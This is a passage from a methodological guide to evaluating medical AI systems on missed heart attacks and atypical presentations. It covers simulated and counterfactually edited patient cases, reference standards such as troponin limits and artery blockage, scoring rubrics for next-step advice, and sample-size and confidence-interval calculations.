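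*Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List*, the symptom checker study described earlier, examined uncommon diseases and atypical presentations separately. Accuracy was about 30% lower for uncommon diseases than for common ones, and the drop for atypical presentations was larger. A suite should put the two kinds of case in separate strata.

Medical images can also be unusual because the anatomy they show is rare. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) created AdversarialAnatomyBench, a set of 200 images that pairs each picture of rare anatomy with a matching picture of normal anatomy. The questions are simple, such as how many fingers a hand has. Across 22 models, average accuracy was 74% for normal anatomy and 29% for rare anatomy. GPT-5 did best on the rare images, with 43.0% accuracy, compared with 79.9% on the normal ones.

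Most of the wrong answers would have been correct for an ordinary body. When a hand had more than five fingers, the models answered "five" in 80% of cases. A warning about rare anatomy helped most of the models shown, but only by 5 to 13 percentage points. The researchers used public images, some of which the models may have seen in training. The newest models may do better than those of 2025.

AdversarialAnatomyBench tests visible anatomical differences such as an extra finger, so it doesn't test the reasoning needed to suspect a heart attack in a patient without chest pain, who gives the doctor no such clue. Its matched pairs are still worth copying, because they show how much accuracy falls when the same question is asked about an unusual patient.

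Studies of common diseases with unusual presentations are harder to find. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) compared 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, with 28 cases of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that the paper abbreviates as "RP" (not to be read as "rare presentation"). The study therefore compares a common disease with a rare one, rather than typical and unusual presentations of the same disease. It also excluded patients with other serious illnesses that could confuse the diagnosis, who are often the patients in whom a common disease looks unusual.

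The four Chinese models correctly diagnosed between 82% and 93% of the COPD cases. They did worse on relapsing polychondritis but improved with more information. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, for example, rose from 32% to 71% when it was given the examination and test results. Test results might similarly help real heart attack patients get the right diagnosis, but only if somebody orders the tests.

Shikino and colleagues' 2024 study of GPT-4, discussed earlier, used common diseases with atypical presentations. GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in only three of the 25 cases. It is very unlikely to have memorised them, because Shikino and colleagues tested it a week after a Japanese journal published them. The vignettes are a good example of what an evaluator needs because they also give the original misdiagnosis, which few test cases do.

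### Simulated patients

Simulation lets an evaluator decide exactly what is wrong with a patient and what the patient reveals. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated consultations about headache and facial pain. They began each case by choosing one of 33 diagnoses, which gave about 30 patients per diagnosis. They then set the facts that the official classification of headaches requires for that diagnosis and chose the remaining details at random from plausible ranges. A hypnic headache, for instance, has to last between 15 minutes and four hours, so the simulated patient's headaches did too.

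Each patient also had a speaking style based on seven traits, such as talkativeness, fluency in English and a tendency to play down pain. A simulated doctor asked questions from a fixed script, and a small language model turned the patient's facts into answers. Another model checked that the answers added no symptoms.

The researchers tested the effect of missing information by supplying 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the history. At 20%, the doctor asked about only eight of 40 clinical features. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini then read the transcripts and answered questions about the diagnosis, tests, drugs and urgency. On the questions about tests, they could answer that it was inappropriate to decide from the information available.

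With a full history, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis somewhere in its list in 97.5% of cases, and GPT-5-mini did so in 84.9%. The next table shows the results when most of the history was missing. Its last row shows under-triage, or advising less urgent care than the patient needs.

| Result | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
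|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about tests that the model declined to make | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Average number of diagnoses suggested | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Emergencies for which the model advised routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

A careful doctor who knew so little would ask more questions or consider more possibilities. The models rarely did either. For patients with bleeding around the brain, both models advised against a lumbar puncture (taking fluid from the lower back with a needle) whenever they were given 40% or less of the history, even when their own lists of possible diagnoses included the bleeding.

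Two features of the test may have raised the rate of under-triage, though the models could still have chosen urgent care. The models had to rate urgency by choosing one of four levels of care, and could not ask a question or decline to answer. Every transcript also ended by stating that the neurological examination was normal, which would reassure many doctors. The triage results cover only emergencies, so they don't show how many people with harmless headaches a more cautious model would send to hospital.

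GPT-5.2 under-triaged 23.5% of the women with emergencies and 7.3% of the men. Auger and Scott report an odds ratio of 3.2, with an interval of 1.4 to 7.1, but 3.2 is the ratio of the two percentages, which imply an odds ratio of about 3.9. The difference is large either way, though its exact size is uncertain. The women and men were also different simulated patients, so some of the difference could come from their diagnoses or from how much history the model received. Giving the model each transcript twice, with only the sex changed, would show how much of the difference is due to sex.

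Every case in Auger and Scott's study met the official criteria for its diagnosis, so only the details that the criteria leave open could vary, although Auger and Scott describe the patients as covering both typical and atypical presentations. Every patient also had pain in the head or face, so the study could not include a brain haemorrhage without a headache, the equivalent of a heart attack without chest pain. The study is therefore mainly a test of missing information.

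The method might work better for heart attacks, because the international criteria don't require chest pain. An evaluator could take combinations of symptoms from records of missed cases and use the simulation to vary how patients describe them.

No one seems to have published a rerun on later models. The researchers have withheld the transcripts to keep them out of training data, though they may share them on request for non-commercial research. This protects the test but makes it harder for others to find out whether newer models are safer.

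An evaluator who asks a language model to invent patients may get a worse set of cases than they already have. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, asked GPT-4o to generate 1,000 heart attack patients, and 93% of them were men, compared with about 61% in US data. The evaluator should therefore set the age, sex and symptoms first, as Auger and Scott did with the facts of their headache cases, and use the model only for the wording.

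Simulated conversations can also supply new test questions. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations (2025)* describes a system in which one language model plays the doctor and another the patient. Two more models look for mistakes, and the system turns each mistake into a single question for other models. These questions are quick to reuse, but they are skewed towards the kinds of cases the doctor model got wrong.

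### Changing one fact at a time

A controlled edit changes one fact in an existing case and leaves the rest alone. If the system's advice changes, the evaluator knows the likely reason. Krieger and colleagues used this method on 50 real hospital notes. They changed the patient's gender and asked GPT-4o for ten possible diagnoses, running each version 100 times. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the notes, with the female version doing worse in eight and better in three.

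Most of the differences were small. For one of the heart attacks, the correct diagnosis ranked 2.75 on average in the female version and 2.02 in the male version. It was near the top of the list in both, so the difference might not affect a patient's care. An evaluator testing for safety should ask what the person should do as well as what the diagnosis is.

The same applies when an edit removes a symptom. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification? (2026)* describes a procedure that deletes one symptom at a time. Deleting an important symptom should shift a sound model towards other diseases that fit the remaining ones, while deleting a minor symptom should make little difference. By this standard, a model may reasonably assign a heart attack a lower probability once the chest pain is gone, but the remaining risk can still be high enough to justify an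 ambulance.

Editing a case can easily make it contradict itself. The instructions in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning (2026)* require everything except the targeted evidence to stay exactly as it was. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning (2026)* allows further changes where the same fact appears twice or another statement conflicts with the edit. The second rule is safer for patient records, because an edit that removes a patient's chest pain might otherwise leave "pain eased by spray" in her notes.

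*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* also forbids inserted text that reveals the diagnosis. Of 636 records, 626 remained after editing and checking. The automatic checks included whether the software had changed the right words, but a doctor still needs to judge whether the patients described could exist.

### Why each emergency needs a harmless pair

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote both emergency and non-emergency cases for each of ten conditions, so that a model could not do well by sending everyone to hospital. Only 25 of the 50 vignettes needed immediate emergency care, so a model that always recommended it would be wrong half the time.

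The six models that Cai and colleagues tested in August 2026 did much better than that rule. They recommended emergency care in 93% to 100% of their answers to the emergency cases and did not recommend it in 96% to 100% of their answers to the others. Cai and colleagues ran every vignette three times. For three of the 25 emergencies, at least one of Claude Opus 4.8's three answers was not urgent enough, so a single run can miss a dangerous mistake.

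### Four edits to a heart attack vignette

This invented vignette can be edited in the same way: "A 52-year-old woman has had pressure behind her breastbone for an hour. She is short of breath and sweating, and she has vomited once." She is having a heart attack and needs an ambulance. Each edit in the table builds on the previous one. The harmless case has the same symptoms but adds a reason she can safely stay at home.

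| Edit | Heart attack | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delete the chest pressure | Woman, 52. For an hour she has been short of breath and sweating, and she has vomited once. | Woman, 52. For an hour on a rough ferry crossing she was short of breath and sweating, and she vomited once. This happens on every crossing. She felt well soon after landing. |
| 2. State that there is no pain | The same, plus: "She has no pain in her chest, arms, neck, jaw or upper abdomen." | Woman, 52. She had the same symptoms yesterday, also without pain. A hospital found normal ECGs and troponin results and diagnosed a panic attack. She is well today and asks whether to go back. |
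| 3. Add a misleading explanation | The same, plus: "Her son came home from school with a stomach bug two days ago, and she thinks she has caught it." | Woman, 52. She vomited once this morning and thinks she has caught her son's stomach bug. She was short of breath and sweating only while vomiting, and had no pain. She has been eating and drinking normally since. |
| 4. Change her age to 78 | The same, but the woman is 78 and the child is her grandson. | Woman, 78. She had the same symptoms this morning and thinks she has caught her grandson's stomach bug. A doctor has since examined her and found a normal ECG and two normal troponin results. She now feels well. |

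The first two edits test different things. After edit 1, the woman may have chest pain that nobody has mentioned, and a good adviser would ask about it. After edit 2, she has none. If a system recommends an ambulance after edit 1 but not after edit 2, it is probably giving too much weight to the absence of pain. If it first fails after edit 3, that suggests the stomach bug misled it. The evaluator should check the harmless cases before drawing either conclusion, because a system that also sends those women to hospital may only be reacting to any sign of illness.

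Clinicians need to check every pair before anyone uses it. For edit 1, they should search the full record for traces of the deleted pain, such as a heart spray or a triage code for chest pain. They also have to agree that an hour of breathlessness and sweating still justifies an ambulance. The harmless case is harmless as written only if they would be comfortable leaving the woman at home without tests, including an ECG.

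The denial of pain in edit 2 must cover every place where heart pain can occur, because a woman with an aching jaw would belong in a different stratum. In the paired case, the hospital's last troponin sample must be late enough to rule out a heart attack, because troponin takes time to rise after one begins.

For edit 3, the clinicians should ask whether the stomach bug is believable and whether the woman's symptoms still fit a heart attack. Her son's illness doesn't rule out a heart attack. But if the edit also gave her a fever and diarrhoea, she might have both illnesses, and the reviewers could disagree about what the case is testing.

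Changing the patient's age also means changing the details that depend on it. A woman of 78 is unlikely to have a son at school, and a longer record might also mention her job, pregnancies or medicines. The harmless case needs test results because few doctors would dismiss these symptoms in a woman her age based on a description alone.

The woman in edit 4 now closely resembles the 78-year-old with diabetes whose heart attack looked like a stomach upset. Adding diabetes should be a separate edit. Vomiting and fast breathing in a person with diabetes can be signs of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so the reviewers would have to rule that out in the harmless case.

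The clinicians should first read the cases in random order, without seeing the intended answers. They can then say whether each patient could exist and what they would advise. The evaluator should not ask them whether a case is typical, since selecting for typical cases would remove the patients the suite lacks. If a clinician rejects a case as impossible, finding a similar patient in a registry or a record of a missed case is a good reason to keep it.

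A system could still do well on these four pairs by looking only for signs of recovery, because every harmless case ends with the woman feeling better. So the suite also needs heart attacks in which the symptoms have eased by the time the patient asks for advice, and harmless cases in which the symptoms persist.

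## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

An evaluator who invents a patient can decide that she is having a heart attack, but a real patient's diagnosis needs proof, which is often missing in the cases evaluators most want. A doctor who suspects a stomach upset doesn't order a troponin test, so the notes from that visit contain no result that could show the diagnosis was wrong.

The reference standard is the test, outcome or expert judgement used to decide the correct answer for a case. Almost any standard will class a patient with crushing chest pain, ST elevation and a very high troponin as having a heart attack, but a patient with only nausea and a slightly raised troponin may be classed as having one under some standards and not others.

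### Patients whom nobody tested

Selective labels are outcomes known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker chose to test. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have identical electronic records. Doctors notice that 200 of them look grey and sweaty, test them, and find 80 heart attacks. Another 16 of the 800 untested patients are also having heart attacks.

An AI system trained on the test results would learn that 40% of patients with this record have heart attacks. It would then predict 320 heart attacks among the untested patients, twenty times the true number. An evaluator who marks every untested patient as healthy makes the opposite mistake, and would count each of the 16 missed cases as a false alarm when a system correctly flags it.

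*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) deals with this problem using 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. In 2.9% of visits, the patient was tested within ten days. The test was either a stress test, which checks the heart's blood supply while it works hard, or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the coronary arteries and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. The researchers counted a result as positive if the patient went on to have a stent (a metal tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery, as 14.6% of those tested did.

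Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict a positive result from 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of a visit, including past diagnoses, old laboratory results and the main symptom. They then applied it to the quarter of patients they had held back. Taken at face value, its predictions implied 2,738 positive results among high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found. They considered this implausible, so they used the predictions only to choose which untested patients to follow up, not as correct answers.

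### Later heart problems as a check on the model

The researchers checked whether, in the next 30 days, each untested patient had a late heart attack diagnosis confirmed by raised troponin, had a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm, or died. Under widely used guidelines, a 2% risk of such events is high enough to consider testing. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients and 8.3% among the 0.9% of them with the highest predicted risk.

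Doctors may have recognised the danger in some of these patients and judged them too frail to treat, but frailty can't be the whole explanation. Doctors normally order an ECG if they have even a slight suspicion of heart trouble, and many of the high-risk patients had not had one. In the highest-risk group, 4.3% of untested patients without an ECG had an event, as did 6.6% of those without a troponin test, and both rates are well above 2%.

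More direct evidence comes from comparing shifts at the hospital. Some triage teams send more patients for tests than others, and patients don't choose who is on duty when they arrive. High-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts had mortality over the following year 2.5 percentage points lower than those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third. Across patients of all risk levels, mortality did not differ significantly.

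This effect is surprisingly large. In another comparison, the highest-testing shifts tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients and the lowest-testing shifts tested 5.8%. The two comparisons group the shifts differently, but together they suggest one fewer death for every ten or eleven extra tests, even though many of those tests would have found nothing to treat. The result is good evidence that some untested patients needed a test, but the true benefit may well be smaller. It also provides no evidence about patients who would have gone untested even on the highest-testing shifts.

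The untested patients were mostly people without the expected symptoms. At the same predicted risk, patients whose main complaint was chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than others. Chest pain does raise the risk of a blockage, but doctors gave it more weight than it deserved. Mullainathan and Obermeyer measured how strongly each symptom suggests a blockage:

representativeness = share of patients with a blockage who have the symptom ÷ share of patients without a blockage who have it.

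Chest pain and breathlessness score above 1, while nausea and dizziness score below 1. The researchers then ranked patients by how much of their risk came from symptoms scoring above 1. The bottom fifth made up 99.4% of the high-risk patients who went untested. The measure is crude because it uses only nine symptoms and the hospital recorded one symptom per patient. Even so, an evaluator who keeps only cases with a definitive test result will exclude many atypical presentations.

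Later events can't establish each patient's diagnosis either. More than 90% of the highest-risk untested patients had no recorded event, but, as with a look-back, some of them may have had a heart attack that is missing from the records. Some of those who died will have died of other causes. The method is better for choosing which charts to review than for labelling the patients in them. It would also need to be extended to patients aged 80 or over, whom the study excluded.

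### How an electrocardiogram changed the predictions

Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn against assuming that a model is right whenever it disagrees with a doctor, because the doctor can see the patient and hear what she says. To show how much such information matters, they trained a neural network on ECG tracings and combined it with their original model. The predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients with an ECG, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had one.

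The fall was often too small to change the conclusion. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) report in *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* that only 24.7% of those highest-risk patients dropped out of the highest-risk group. The ECG may not account for the whole fall, because the researchers also gave the new model a variable showing whether doctors had tested the patient. Only 29.4% of patients had an ECG on file, so nobody knows how the others' predictions would have changed. An evaluator should not use such a model's output as the correct answer for a test case.

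### Troponin limits for women and men

Even a patient who gets a blood test can be hard to classify. In *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms*, Favaro (2026) describes Karen Humphrey, who went to hospital at 47 with a squeezing feeling in her chest and pain down her arm. Her doctors told her that her troponin was too low for a heart attack. She insisted on more tests, and an X-ray of her arteries showed a 90% blockage. Her visit would go into a test suite as a harmless case if the reference standard required troponin above the hospital's limit, but as an emergency if the standard were based on treatable blockages.

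Healthy women have less troponin in their blood than healthy men, so a limit based mainly on men can be too high for women. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) examines the effect of using separate limits. The trial, High-STEACS, covered 48,282 patients with suspected heart attacks or unstable angina at ten Scottish hospitals. The hospitals switched from an older test to a more sensitive one, with limits of 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. Laboratories ran both tests throughout, so the researchers could see which patients the switch reclassified.

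The number of patients above the limit rose by 42% among women and 6% among men. The separate limits don't explain the whole rise, because the hospitals also changed the test, and the old limit was 40 or 50 ng/l for everyone. The effect of the separate limits alone can be seen by comparing them with the new test's single limit for both sexes, 26 ng/l. For example, a woman with a troponin of 20 ng/l is above the limit for women but below the shared one, while a man with 30 ng/l is above the shared limit but below the limit for men.

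A troponin result above the limit shows that heart muscle has been injured, which can happen without a heart attack. A panel of doctors could classify 1,270 of the women whom only the new test flagged. It found that 401 had a heart attack that began in a coronary artery, and about 195 had one because another illness had left the heart short of oxygen. The other 673 had heart muscle injury from a cause other than a heart attack. An evaluator who relied on troponin alone would record a heart attack for all of these women.

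The new limits did not improve women's outcomes. Before the switch, 18% of women with heart muscle injury had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 17% after it. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events, was 1.11 (interval 0.92 to 1.33). The extra diagnoses could still have been correct. A correct diagnosis can't help much without treatment, and after the switch only 15% of women with injury had a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 34% of men. Many of the women may also have had little to gain from treatment.

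*Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* describes a similar pattern in a Swedish study of 12,489 patients. Using separate troponin limits for women and men increased heart attack diagnoses by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, with no clear effect on later cardiovascular events. CODE-MI, a Canadian trial at 30 hospitals, is testing a lower limit for women. It was active but no longer recruiting in February 2026, according to Veeva's trial listing, *hs-cTn*.

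The official definition has changed since that trial. According to the American Heart Association, the 2026 definition uses sex-specific limits to decide who has heart muscle injury. The American College of Cardiology's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026) explains that the definition also replaces the numbered types of heart attack that Lee and colleagues used with primary, secondary and procedure-related types. An evaluator should therefore store each troponin value with its time, the name of the test and the limits in force, not just the words "troponin negative", so that someone can relabel the case when the definition changes.

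Labeling cases by treatment is especially risky. In the Scottish trial after the switch, 35% of women and 57% of men whose heart attack began in a coronary artery had a procedure to restore blood flow. A suite that counts only treated heart attacks would leave out a larger share of the women. This might also help explain why Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who counted stents and surgery as positive results, found that doctors tested women slightly more than their risk merited. They argue that a cardiologist who sees a blockage has little room for bias about treating it, but their standard would still leave out heart attacks without a blockage to treat.

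### Blocked arteries without ST elevation

A coronary artery can close without causing ST elevation on an ECG. According to the EMOttawa Blog, the emergency physicians Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers proposed in 2018 classifying heart attacks by the state of the artery instead. An occlusion heart attack is one in which an artery is completely or almost completely blocked, whatever the ECG looks like.

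Aslanger, Meyers and Smith report that 25% of heart attacks without ST elevation involve an acutely blocked artery, and that these patients are treated later and die more often. They advocate the new classification, so an evaluator should look for independent estimates before relying on that number. But the idea has reached practical guidance. A flowchart for doctors in the *ACS Reference Guide* includes checking for ECG patterns associated with a blocked artery.

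For AI systems that read ECGs, the choice between the two standards can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose 300 of 1,000 heart attacks have ST elevation and a blocked artery, and 175 of the other 700 (25%) also have a blocked artery. System A flags only the first 300, while System B flags all 475 with a blocked artery.

| Reference standard | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ST elevation | Sensitivity 100%, no false alarms | Sensitivity 100%, 175 false alarms |
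| Blocked artery | Sensitivity 63%, no false alarms | Sensitivity 100%, no false alarms |

Developers face the same choice in training. A system trained only on cardiologists' readings is unlikely to learn signs that cardiologists overlook. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their ECG network first on such readings, then on treatments and later heart problems, so it could learn something the readings didn't contain.

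But requiring a blocked artery is also selective, because a blockage is found only if someone examines the artery before it reopens. In the Scottish trial after the switch, 53% of women and 73% of men whose heart attack began in a coronary artery had the necessary X-ray. An evaluation suite that required this X-ray would again exclude a larger share of women than men.

### Outcomes, panels and guidelines

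An evaluator without a definitive test result can take the correct answer from what later happened to the patient, from a panel of experts or from a clinical guideline, each of which suits different questions.

| Source of the answer | Question it can settle | Main weakness for atypical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Did the disease come to light within a set time? | Patients recover, die without a diagnosis or go elsewhere, and a later heart attack may be a new one |
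| Expert panel | What did the patient most likely have? | The first doctor's notes may be thin, and the experts may disagree |
| Guideline | What should a doctor do with the information available? | It may apply only after a doctor suspects the disease |

The flowchart in the *ACS Reference Guide* starts with a presentation "consistent with suspected ACS", meaning a suspected heart attack or unstable angina. It gives clear instructions for a patient with chest pain, but none for a woman whose doctor suspects gastroenteritis. Before experts can apply it to her case, they have to decide whether her symptoms should have made the doctor suspect ACS.

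Panels need enough information to classify each patient. In High-STEACS, two doctors independently reviewed each patient above the troponin limit, and a third settled disagreements. They could not classify 12% of these patients, a similar proportion of women and men, because admission or discharge letters were missing. The trial kept these patients in its analysis of outcomes, which is better than deleting them. The panel never saw patients whom nobody had suspected of having a heart attack.

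A panel's opinion is also weaker evidence than a confirmed diagnosis, and an AI system may agree with it more often. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, tested the AI system Dr. CaBot on referral letters for patients with undiagnosed illnesses. They dropped 12 of the 84 letters because they were too short or had no diagnosis to compare with. Dr. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 13 of the 26 cases with a diagnosis from a full evaluation (50%), and in 33 of the 46 where experts had only suggested one from the records (72%). The cases with only a suggested diagnosis may have been easier. But experts and an AI system working from similar records can also make the same mistake, and the system's answer would then be scored as correct.

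Some letters may have revealed the diagnosis. In a separate analysis of 26 cases whose letters did not mention the diagnosis, Dr. CaBot named it in eight (31%).

### Hindsight and disagreement

Reviewers who know how a case ended are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. They can use the 78-year-old woman's later test results to establish what disease she had, but those results are misleading evidence of what the first doctor should have done.

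The evaluator can avoid the problem by having two groups of doctors review the cases. The first group reads the whole record, including later tests, and decides whether the patient was having a heart attack at the first visit. The second reads only the information available at that visit and decides what to do next. The second group's cases should include similar patients who turned out to be well, because doctors who know that every case is a missed diagnosis will recommend testing everyone.

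Evaluators should keep cases on which the experts disagree. In the earlier example of 1,000 heart attacks, requiring agreement would remove many of the patients without chest pain. Experts who disagree on the diagnosis also often agree on the next step. Suppose three of five cardiologists think a breathless woman is having a heart attack and two think she has pneumonia. All five might still order a troponin test at once. The suite can then record the diagnosis as disputed, with the votes, and the next step as settled. If the panel splits on the next step too, the evaluator should accept any answer with substantial support and publish the score with and without such cases.

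### The final diagnosis and the right next step

AI systems can be much better at naming a disease at the end of a case than at listing what it might be at the start. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a 2026 study in which Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 published cases. The models first received basic details such as age, sex and symptoms, then examination findings and laboratory results. With all the information, they named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But early in the case, every model failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

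The second result depends on how complete a list had to be, and medical students did the grading. The best models in the study, GPT-5 and Grok 4, are also no longer current. The contrast still matters for someone designing an evaluation, because the models received new information at the next stage even when their list was poor. A real patient might have gone home without the test that produced that information.

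CPC-Bench, a set of tests that Buckley and colleagues built from teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, also presents cases in stages. In 377 cases, OpenAI's o3 model listed up to ten diagnoses after each event in the patient's history. The list included the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases after the first event, and that share was 28 percentage points higher after the fifth. These cases are unusually difficult, and o3 is an old model. More importantly, 27% at the first stage isn't necessarily a failure, since one early symptom may not be enough for anyone to identify the disease.

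It is fairer at that stage to ask what to do next, which CPC-Bench tests as a separate task. A testing plan gets two points if it matches the tests doctors performed or includes all of them along with others, one point if it differs but would have helped, and none if it would not have helped. GPT-4.1 marked the plans and agreed with physicians 84% of the time, so doctors should check a sample of any marks a model gives.

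This scale suits teaching cases, in which the doctors' tests eventually led to the diagnosis, but it would work badly for missed cases. If the first doctor ordered no tests, every plan would include all the tests performed, so even advice to go home and rest could earn full marks. The scale also doesn't penalize ordering every available test. For a missed case, the standard has to be what the panel thinks the doctor should have done.

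### Scoring "heart attack not excluded, test now"

The 78-year-old woman's case shows how such a standard could work. At 14:40 on the day of her first visit, her doctor knew her symptoms and had an inconclusive ECG. The correct answer at that moment was "heart attack not excluded, test now". Evaluators could mark an AI system advising her doctor as follows.

| Points | The system's advice |
|---|---|
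| 2 | Keep her in the emergency department, test her troponin and repeat the ECG now, because she may be having a heart attack |
| 1 | Do the same tests now, without mentioning a heart attack |
| 0 | Send her home, arrange the tests for another day, or treat a heart attack as excluded |
| 0 | Start a treatment that only a confirmed heart attack would justify |

The score depends on the system's advice, not on the order in which it lists possible diagnoses. A system that lists gastroenteritis first and a heart attack third, but recommends an immediate troponin test, gets two points. One that lists a heart attack first but recommends an appointment on Monday gets none, and the evaluator also records under-triage. One or two points count as flagging the patient when calculating sensitivity. The panel should also list in advance any tests that would be unjustified at this stage, such as immediate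 catheterisation, and take off a point for each one the system recommends.

An answer that asks for more information can be correct, but only if it also recommends the urgent step. Expressing doubt should not earn points by itself, even though Auger and Scott's models rarely withheld an answer when most of the history was missing. A response of "I can't tell from this description" should get no points because it would leave the woman no safer.

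If the system talks to patients, the answer that earns two points is to call an ambulance now because of a possible heart attack. In either setting, the harmless case in the pair needs its own marking scheme, because "test now" is a false alarm for the 78-year-old woman who has recovered and already has a normal ECG and two normal troponin results.

The correct answer can change within hours. The next table follows a similar invented patient whose doctor did order troponin. It uses the Scottish limit of 16 ng/l for women.

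| Time | New information | Diagnosis | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:40 | Symptoms for an hour, inconclusive ECG | Open | Test troponin now and keep her under observation |
| 15:30 | Troponin 12 ng/l | Still open, because troponin takes time to rise | Repeat the troponin test and the ECG |
| 17:30 | Troponin 48 ng/l | Heart attack | Admit her and start treatment |

At 15:30, a system that says a heart attack has been ruled out gets no points, even though the only troponin result is normal. At 17:30, a system that answers "not excluded, test again tomorrow" also gets no points. The evaluator should score each stage separately and give the system the correct information before the next one, as Rao and colleagues did. The evaluator should also record any earlier answer that would have sent the patient home.

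The original woman's case has to stop at 14:40 because her doctor never ordered the blood test, so nobody knows what it would have found. If an evaluator fills in a plausible number, the case is no longer a real missed diagnosis.

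## Setting sample sizes and counting false alarms

Once every case has a correct answer, the evaluator can count how many the AI system gets right. As in the first imaginary suite, the score depends on the mix of patients, and it is also unreliable if there are too few of them. Take an invented model that recognises 98% of heart attacks with chest pain and 70% of those without. In a suite where 5% of the heart attacks lack chest pain, its overall sensitivity is

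0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%.

In a suite where 35% lack chest pain, it is

0.65 × 98% + 0.35 × 70% = 88.2%.

The model is equally bad at recognising heart attacks without chest pain in both suites. Scoring each stratum separately would show this, but only if the stratum has enough cases. If the first suite has 100 heart attacks, only five lack chest pain, so each one changes the stratum's score by 20 points.

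### How many cases a stratum needs

Suppose the model flags 35 of 50 heart attacks without chest pain, or 70%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*),

where *s* is the sensitivity and *n* the number of cases. The product *s* × (1 − *s*) measures how much the results vary from case to case, and dividing by *n* reflects the way that chance averages out over more cases. The square root gives the standard error, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. With 50 cases the margin is about 13 points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The interval around Pope and colleagues' 2.1% expresses the same kind of uncertainty.

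To find the number of cases needed for a chosen margin, rearrange the formula:

*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ margin².

A margin of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0025, or about 323 cases. The audit table had 30 cells for heart attacks without chest pain, so reaching that margin in every cell would require nearly 9,700 cases. Few evaluators could collect that many, so it is more realistic to choose a few strata where a bad result would change a decision and combine the rest.

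The simple formula works poorly in small strata. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations where the model's true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which common statistics packages can calculate, or a Bayesian equivalent. The choice matters little for 35 out of 50, where the Wilson interval runs from 56% to 81%, but it matters more near 0% or 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrapping small test sets. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by redrawing the same cases at random. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

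If the model misses none of 60 heart attacks, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. Let *p* be the true miss rate. The chance of 60 cases in a row without a miss is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, and this drops to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. A good shortcut, called the rule of three, is

highest plausible miss rate = 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. A perfect score on 60 cases is compatible with missing one heart attack in 20. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the model would need a perfect score on 300 cases.

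Comparing two versions of a model also takes more cases than people often expect. When each version is tested on different patients, an evaluator needs about 290 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in sensitivity from 70% to 80%. Testing both on the same patients reduces the number needed, because some cases are hard for both versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference case by case for this reason. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results, about 150 shared cases would be enough.

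These calculations don't account for bias in how the cases were chosen. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A margin of error describes the wider population only if the cases resemble a random sample of it. Fifty published case reports with unusual symptoms such as earache and hiccups would give the same 13-point margin as 50 patients from a hospital's records, but they would be a much worse guide to accuracy on future patients.

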